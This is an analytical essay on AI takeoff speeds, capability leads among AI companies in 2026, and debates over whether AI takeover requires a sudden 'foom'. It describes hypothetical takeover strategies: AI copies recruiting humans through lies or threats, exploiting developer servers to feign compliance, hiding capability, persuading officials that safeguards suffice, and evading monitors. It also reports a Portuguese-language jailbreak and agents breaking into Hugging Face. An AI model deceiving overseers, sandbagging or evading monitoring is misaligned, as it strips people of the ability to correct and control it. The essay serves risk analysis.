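If one company is three months behind another, it has 84% of the leader's capability when both double every year, but only an eighth when both double every month. So if both companies speed up together, the leader can go from slightly ahead to far ahead, even if the follower still matches everything it does three months later.

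A decisive strategic advantage has to be enough to defeat all opposition combined, so an eightfold advantage over one rival does not qualify. If capabilities simply added up, eight followers acting together would match the leader, and armies and governments would also be on their side. But for three months no single competitor would come close to the leader, which could use that time to hold the others back.

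The table assumes that the lead stays at three months while everything speeds up. That assumption may not hold, and a well-known argument about slow takeoffs failed because of this problem.

### Hoarded ideas and shared ones

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued that one project could come to dominate the world even if AI took years to transform it. He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since industrialization began, a country 30 years ahead of its competitors in technology could probably have conquered them. At the faster speed, a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies, so one of them might keep such a lead for the few years it needed.

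One objection is that nobody conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo answered that spies and defectors then had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy. An AI company might need to protect its ideas for only a few years, or even months, and could keep them all in one place.

In 2021 he withdrew a central part of the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In his simple model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to hoard or share them. The more ideas a project has access to, the faster it finds new ones.

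Suppose a project is 300 ideas ahead of its rivals, who gain 100 ideas a year, so its lead is three years. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and 300 ideas become a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need to hoard 3,000 ideas.

It would get them if every project hoarded everything. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The gap between them widens, but a car that set off three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If most ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. Say that by the time progress is ten times as fast, each project has gained 9,000 public ideas, and the leader has found 1,000 of its own to its rival's 900:

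| | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| At the old pace | 300 | 3 years |
| Ten times faster, everyone hoards | 3,000 | 3 years |
| Ten times faster, most ideas public | 400 | Under 5 months |

In the bottom row, the leader's lead over its rival has grown by 100 ideas but shrunk by more than two and a half years. Kokotajlo estimates that the leader would need three years to dominate at the faster pace, so its remaining lead is far too short.

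One reader asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. Counting ideas makes the mistake easier to see. Thirty years at the old pace and three years at the new one both produce 3,000 ideas, so the lead needed to dominate is the same. The leader started with a tenth of that, and speeding everyone up doesn't supply the rest.

The same correction applies to the three-month example. If public ideas keep the leader at 1.2 times the follower's capability as the doubling time falls from a year to a month, the lead shrinks from three months to about a week.

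Kokotajlo concluded that a strong automatic force works against any one project dominating, to the extent that many projects share in the progress. But he thought the force might be too weak if one company was doing, say, 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Christiano had agreed that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to win a war, because small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, probably one that its own AIs had already taken over, using better technology for lobbying and political campaigns until it controlled the US government. The company would then need an advantage over the people who run the government, which is a much lower threshold than an advantage over its army.

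The model treats leaks as something a project chooses, but spies and departing employees also spread ideas without the project's consent, and these leaks may not speed up as much as research does. If each discovery takes six months to leak, a project that makes 100 discoveries a year has about 50 that nobody else knows. At 1,000 a year, it has about 500 with the same security. Kokotajlo accepted this point and thought it made domination more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, though he was unsure whether it outweighed the shrinking of leads.

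The model also treats all ideas as equal and immediately useful, but later ideas in a field tend to be harder to find, and turning ideas into working technology takes money and people that could have gone into research. One commenter therefore expected different projects to get ahead in different fields. He or she distinguished a broad advantage across many abilities from a tall one in a single important ability. A project with a modest overall lead could be dangerous if it had a tall advantage in hacking, for instance.

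This leaves out hardware, which may matter more than any of these factors. Everyone can use a published idea, but two companies can't run their models on the same chip at once. Even if all AI research became public, the company with the most chips could still run the most copies of its AI. Yudkowsky makes this distinction between designs and computers, and it counts against Hanson's expectation that advantages would spread.

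Nobody knows how large a lead is enough to win. One commenter suggested an upper limit: an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by ordinary military force. The lower limit is much harder to guess, because clever persuasion or an unguarded weakness might let an AI win without an army. Another commenter pointed to the European powers, which came close to dominating the world with better technology, but as a group of rivals rather than a single power.

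### How close the leading companies are

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Hong found the two models roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google released three new models in the same ten days. In October, its Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's older Fable 5.1, the closest Google had been to the leaders since February, according to Stewart.

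Which model leads depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its main index, but ranks Astra ahead on scientific work by agents and on robotics. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra first on a benchmark of especially valuable work, but judge it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that it was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, with a record score in mathematics, but three points behind in software engineering. The industry usually gains 14 points a year, so the two-point overall lead is about seven weeks of progress.

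Models with equal scores can differ in cost, which affects how many copies a company can afford to run. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If that held for other work, a company could run 20 copies of Astra for the cost of one copy of Fable. But OpenAI made the comparison itself, running Fable at its most expensive setting and Astra at a lower one, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

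These companies also depend on one another much as Hanson described. TecAdmin lists Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services among the places where customers can use Fable 5.2, so Google earns money when a competitor's model does well.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a little further back. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures their lag as the time since a company's publicly available model first reached the same score. On December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days. Kimi had been 64 days behind when it came out a month earlier, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

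The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports another estimate, from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models. Mozilla compared the length of tasks that models complete half the time, a measure developed by METR, and found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. If the doubling time fell to a month and the gap stayed at 4.4 months, they could complete tasks 21 times as long.

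Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. On those figures, they would catch up in about 11 months. That is doubtful if part of their speed comes from copying, because a follower can use distillation to get closer to the leader but has nothing left to copy once it catches up.

Someone who has a model's file may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up with at least 64 specialized chips for running it. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A small group that downloads a leading open model may have an AI nearly as capable as a large company's, but the group can run far fewer copies.

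All these gaps are between publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally as well as selling it. thezvi reports that OpenAI calls it the first model it has released externally to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's own risk rules. That wording doesn't rule out an internal model having met the threshold sooner.

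Release dates also reflect business decisions. A company might rush out a model because a competitor has just released one, or keep its best model private and use it to speed up its own research. Two companies with similar public benchmark scores could therefore be months apart without the one behind knowing it. A three-month lead would make little difference if capability doubled yearly, but if it doubled monthly, the leader would be eight times as capable.

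## Whether AI could be dangerous without a rapid rise

An AI could be dangerous without a rapid rise if it started out strong enough to win a conflict with people, gained power too gradually for anyone to object in time, or became so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. Slow improvement does make small leads matter less, and it gives people years to notice a danger and respond.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people, it will kill everyone. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier objected that this conclusion depends on AI improving very suddenly. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute, replied in *Contra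 Collier on IABIED* that it doesn't. Whether it does depends partly on how much harm AI could do without a foom.

### Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs

Karnofsky argues in an essay on Cold Takes that an AI's starting power could make it dangerous. He supposes that the first human-level AI is no cleverer than a skilled person and has no body, but can do any job that someone could do remotely from a computer. Its developer can immediately run several hundred million copies. He assumes, without arguing for it, that the copies want to overthrow humanity and will co-operate to do it. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. Karnofsky thinks they could succeed, meaning they could kill, enslave or confine everyone.

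At first the copies are very capable but vulnerable, because they run on machines that other people own and can switch off. So their first task is to find somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit people through lies, threats or sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover, and get these allies to rent servers and land. They could also exploit security holes in their developer's servers to appear to be working hard for the company while they pursued their own plans. If AIs already operated military drones, they might defend a site by force.

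From a safe base, the AIs could earn money, buy hardware and build weapons. They wouldn't need to stay completely hidden. People might know that the AIs wanted independence without realizing how many there were or what they intended. Once the base could do serious damage, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.

Karnofsky's argument therefore involves growth in power, but that growth can be slow if people notice it late. Suppose people need a year to respond. If they notice when the AIs have a thousandth of the power needed to win, the AIs must double their power about ten times, or once every five weeks, to win in time. If people notice only when the AIs have a quarter of the power needed, doubling every six months is enough.

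A 2010 LessWrong post, *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, describes a related case in which self-improvement stops early. A supercomputer makes itself 100,000 times faster and then reaches a hard limit. According to the post, this might still be enough to take over every car, satellite and factory that can receive a signal, though the figures were only illustrative. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a ceiling above the threshold, so the AI would become dangerous before its growth stopped.

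### Whether the AIs would get that far

Karnofsky's most doubtful premise is that the AIs all want the same thing. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier similarly asked why every copy of the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story would stay loyal to the others throughout. If one copy in a million reported the plot, a population of 300 million would contain 300 informers. But people can't count on informers, because copies of the same model may nearly all make the same choice. The attack on Hugging Face suggests something in between, since many of the agents that had communicated without permission didn't join it.

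Rival AIs might also keep one another in check. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many fears about new weapons, but thinks it fails if AIs everywhere prefer co-operating with each other to obeying people. The danger then depends on the combined strength of the AIs compared with that of all humans. This is true, but it makes the assumption of a shared goal even more demanding, because AIs from competing companies would have to agree on a plan and trust one another to carry it out, when some of them might do better by siding with people.

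Collier also doubts that intelligence is enough to solve the practical problems of taking over the world. The book's story relies heavily on the AI's skill at biological engineering, but the biologists she consulted thought such work would need many rounds of slow experiments. Karnofsky's AIs have an easier task, since they can hire people remotely to do physical work. However, anyone they hire might go to the police, the same problem the traveller in Yvain's Roman game had with his metalsmiths.

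Collier calls taking over the world "a two-place function", meaning that success depends on how well people defend themselves as much as on what the AIs can do. In her view, no level of intelligence guarantees success. She expects AIs to pass through a wide range of ability in which they surpass human experts but can't defeat everyone alone. What happens in that range would depend on how people respond, with help from other AIs.

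One possible defence, proposed in the 2010 post, is a "shield AI" that would hunt down any AI whose power was growing too quickly. It would have strict limits on how much of the world's resources it could take for itself, and it could respond far faster than a committee. But the post's author worried that if it worked too well, people might be unable to remove it.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points out that civil wars have warning signs too, yet people still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. He also thinks that making only a few AIs could be more dangerous than making many, because one that escaped would have little competition for server space. His argument is convincing about what a hostile population of this size could do from a secure base, but it is much weaker evidence that the AIs would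 all be hostile or would ever get such a base.

### Slow change with nobody in charge

Christiano expects AI to transform the world gradually. His main reason, as Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), is that somebody usually builds a slightly worse but already useful version of an invention first. Christiano still gave fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

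In a gradual takeoff, people would see that something enormous was happening, could test AIs slightly below human level, and would have time to involve governments. But so many companies and countries would influence the result that nobody could control it. In a fast takeoff, whoever owned the first powerful AI could in principle do everything right without persuading anyone else.

Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes how a gradual takeoff could end badly. AI makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, but what they can measure isn't always what they want. For example, a police force could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. Each change looks like an improvement, but people gradually understand less of how their society works, until they can no longer correct it. Christiano also considers AIs that seek influence and behave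 well only while that helps them gain it. During a war or some other crisis, many of them might stop co-operating at the same time.

Gradual progress might also give less warning than Christiano expects. Alexander imagines an AI whose intelligence triples every year, on a scale where an average person scores 100. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200, at the same proportional rate, takes it past human level and transforms society.

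An AI could also hide its progress. In another of Alexander's examples, an AI has a score of 200, which doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. It only has to pretend to be less intelligent than it is for a year. Outsiders would see slow progress followed by a foom, although the AI had been improving steadily.

Yudkowsky does not accept that even the underlying progress will be smooth. He points to human evolution, in which the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase produced an animal that could take over the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so easy improvements went unused. He expects AI companies to find such improvements early because they are trying to make their products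 useful. Christiano's answer persuaded Alexander not to give the comparison much weight.

### Losing control before the economy speeds up

Kokotajlo thinks people pay too much attention to economic growth when judging how close the danger is. He would rather ask when the *point of no return* will come, meaning the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come years before an AI openly takes power, and also before the economy grows noticeably faster.

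He argues that the two events depend on different abilities. An AI might need only to be good at persuasion or hacking to escape human control, whereas faster economic growth requires AI to do much useful work in many industries. The delays also differ, since companies may take years to adopt a new technology widely enough to affect the world economy, while an AI seeking control has only to neutralize the people who could stop it. Unless the abilities and delays happen to match, one event will come well before the other.

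Kokotajlo gives an example of an AI that starts out powerful and is dangerous without growing rapidly. It is very good at predicting how people behave, but each hour of its thinking costs $10,000. Running one copy nonstop for a year would cost about $88 million, far too much to replace ordinary workers, though a government could afford several copies. The AI persuades officials that their safeguards are adequate, and they lose control of it while the economy grows at its usual rate.

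Kokotajlo also uses the example of European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. The Industrial Revolution had not begun, and by his account the growth of world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. Anyone watching for a jump in economic growth would have seen it only after much of the conquest was over.

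The European example supports Kokotajlo's point about economic statistics, but it is weaker evidence that slow growth is dangerous. Europe's power grew over centuries, yet its victims, such as the Aztecs, often had little time to respond. Growth that looks slow as a world average can still be too fast for the people it reaches. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such comparisons.

Christiano wasn't convinced when they discussed the argument. He still expected economic growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because companies can develop and release new AI products much faster than they could earlier technologies. If he is right, people will get some warning from the economy, though they would still have to act on it.

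Barnett objects to AIs seizing power by violence, but thinks a gradual loss of control would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people willingly transferred power to AIs through laws and trade. He expects people to live comfortably on investments, welfare, help from relatives and jobs where customers prefer a human. Consent is an important difference, but it doesn't make the result safe. People might agree to every step without wanting the society those steps lead to, and the AIs in charge could later cut off the welfare payments.

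### Too useful to switch off

People might also see AI's power growing and let it continue because they depend on AI. Karnofsky thinks people will do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. He expects scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble, but doesn't think they will persuade the world to give up AI. He also expects AIs waiting for a chance to take over to mostly behave well, since that gets them more copies, more responsibilities and control of more machines.

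Stopping AI development could be expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier wrote that most AI safety organizations consider such policies impossible to carry out and believe they would "tank the global economy" if anyone did. Harms replied that people could keep using existing AI tools and that ordinary economic progress would continue.

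A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* guessed that AI accounted for more than 10% of the value of the largest American companies, and perhaps 20% of current growth in the US economy. A ban might therefore cause a market crash and a small recession. Another commenter pointed out that much less of the stock market had depended on AI five years earlier, and asked whether this obstacle to a ban would be smaller or larger in another five years.

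The earlier arithmetic on how long people take to respond applies only if they are willing to respond. Suppose people will stop AI only when they think the danger outweighs the benefits they would lose by giving it up. If their estimates of the danger and the benefits both double every two years, whichever is larger stays larger. Anyone who tolerates AI now will still tolerate it 20 years later, when both estimates are about a thousand times as large. Slower growth doesn't help, because if each doubling took ten years, the same thing would happen over a century.

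A frightening but survivable accident could change this by raising people's estimate of the danger. Developers can also stop some activities before a serious accident, as OpenAI did when it paused its most advanced training in September 2026. Withdrawing models that hospitals, banks or armies already relied on would be much harder. But dependence on AIs is dangerous only if they have, or later acquire, goals that conflict with ours. People depend just as heavily on electricity without risking a takeover, because the power grid has no goals.

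### Whether the 2025 book needs foom

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms tests Collier's objection by going through Peter Wildeford's summary of the book, written for another review. According to the summary, superintelligence is possible, developers don't understand AI well enough to give it the goals they want, training an AI to be capable gives it goals of its own, and nearly any goals would give it a reason to seek power. The summary's remaining claims are that people get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe and that they will almost certainly fail. Harms argues that all the claims before these two hold whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

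Collier, too, objects to the one-chance claim. The book argues that people will fail because they can't learn from their mistakes, but she thinks people will have more than one attempt if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast. She also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't depend on one.

In the discussion that followed, Collier withdrew part of her criticism. She agreed she should have been more careful with the word "FOOM", and said the book's argument needs only "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. She also agreed that building superintelligence would carry an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objected to the certainty in the book's title.

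In the book's story, a company called Galvanic leaves an AI called Sable to think for 16 hours overnight. Sable works out how to escape, and takes over the world within months. Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately delayed any intelligence explosion until after Sable had won, to show that their argument doesn't need one. Collier replied that Sable still gains a decisive new ability overnight. One of her critics thought Sable only had more of the problem-solving ability that earlier AIs had, because of the kind of technical advances that often arrive together in a new model.

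Collier had said that Sable invents a new language for its thoughts, but Sable's engineers had already designed it to reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Another commenter noted that Sable does develop new ways of thinking, and that these make Galvanic's monitoring tools fail. That could happen without a foom. For example, a monitor that takes every sentence literally might miss a dangerous plan once the AI learns sarcasm.

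The book gives a real example of a safeguard failing to carry over fully from one language to another. In late 2022 companies trained chatbots to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, using examples in English. In 2024 users were still finding that asking in Portuguese helped them get forbidden material. This failure didn't require a sudden rise in intelligence. But people discovered it without suffering a catastrophe, which is the kind of learning that Collier thinks gradual progress allows.

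### Only one try

A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* explained why foom might be essential to the one-chance claim. If a single AI goes quickly from experiment to world domination, its makers can't correct it afterwards. Without foom, many AIs gradually take on more responsibility, and people can release imperfect ones, watch them fail and fix the next version. The commenter compared this to genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. Each generation might gain more wealth and influence than the last, without any single superhuman ever taking over.

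Someone else replied that the claim is about the first "sufficiently critical try", not the first human-level AI or even the first superintelligence. A try is critical in this sense if people would permanently lose control by getting the AI's goals wrong. There are two ways to reject the argument. Defences might improve along with AI, so that any failure could be contained. Or people might learn enough from earlier AIs, and get enough help from them, to succeed at the first critical try.

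Harms thinks that learning from weaker AIs is valuable but doesn't count as a second chance. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Previous space missions would make success more likely, but failure would still kill everyone. The comparison shows well that earlier work can be useful even when there is only one chance. However, there is only one chance in this example because there is so little time. If astronomers had spotted the asteroid ten years earlier, engineers could have tried again.

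In 2026 Yudkowsky defended the claim at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that some failures can't be undone. NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars illustrates this. Its engineers had sensibly made its software updatable by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could never receive another correction. Yudkowsky treats speed as a separate difficulty, and he says critics wrongly take him to mean that AI would win instantly or that people can learn nothing from earlier models.

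A second example is a fault that developed slowly. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel vapours had leaked past a valve for months and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience with other probes, but they couldn't fully reproduce 11 months in space on the ground. They had plenty of time to fix the problem but didn't know about it.

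Speed matters more in Yudkowsky's third example, the Maginot Line, which France built to stop a German invasion. French commanders expected German troops to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, long enough for France to send reinforcements. In 1940 the Germans got through quickly, and France fell. Yudkowsky is right that the invasion was a continuous process and that France still couldn't try again after Germany conquered it. But France lost partly because the Germans moved faster than the French could respond. If crossing the forest had taken two months, the French could have moved their army.

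Barnett asks what "one-shot" adds to saying that extinction is irreversible, since that is true whatever the cause. If it means that people have to succeed on their first try, the claim depends on what counts as a try. Deflecting a small asteroid might count as practice for deflecting a large one, and by a similar standard, the first try at surviving AI was in 2019, with the language model GPT-2.

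The best answer to Barnett is that a try is useful practice to the extent that it resembles the dangerous case. Yudkowsky's essay argues that no safe test of an AI can resemble the dangerous case closely enough, because the test is safe. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, because they may behave well until the sum is worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that can't defeat people has a reason to obey them, and that reason disappears once it can.

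### Which step depends on speed

The faster AI capability grows, the less the last AI that people understand resembles the first one that could defeat them. Suppose developers need six months to study a model thoroughly and fix its faults. If capability doubles every year, their newest model is about 1.4 times as capable as the latest one they understand. If it doubles every month, the newest model is 64 times as capable.

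Slow growth may also produce more failed takeovers to learn from. Suppose some AIs are reckless enough to attempt a takeover once they have half the power they need. If AI power doubles every year and a new model appears every two months, about six models will reach that stage before one can win. If power doubles every week, there may be none. But a patient AI would wait until it could win, as in Alexander's example, so even slow growth doesn't guarantee that people will see a failed attempt first.

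| Step in the argument | Whether it depends on speed |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | No |
| Developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals | Partly, because slow progress gives them longer to learn how |
| An AI with the wrong goals will seek power | No |
| Some AI, or group of AIs, will be able to defeat everyone | Partly, because defences have longer to improve |
| People can't recover from that defeat | No |
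| People will fail to make the first such AI safe | Yes, more than any other step |

So there could be a single critical try without a foom, as Harms claims. But if AI improves slowly, it is much harder to defend the claim that people would almost certainly fail that try. Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to show that safe experiments would teach people too little, however long they spent on them. The comparison with lending ten dollars is a good reason to worry about this, but it doesn't establish how much people could learn, and employers and banks do find some people they can trust with large sums.

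Yudkowsky has become more open to a long period before any foom. In 2021 he said he was surprised by how much AI had improved just from more computing power, without the self-improvement he had thought necessary when he debated Hanson. This made it easier for him to imagine AI becoming somewhat more capable than people without a foom. He also found it more plausible that AI might then stay at useful levels short of superintelligence for a while, though he wasn't sure this would help.

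The AI of late 2026 looks much like what he described. It can solve famous mathematical problems, but it still makes mistakes in ordinary research that a manager would send back. Developers have been learning from its failures, with mixed results. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but two months later another of its models found a gap in the internet filter. OpenAI could stop the model, investigate and try again because the model wasn't powerful enough to prevent this.
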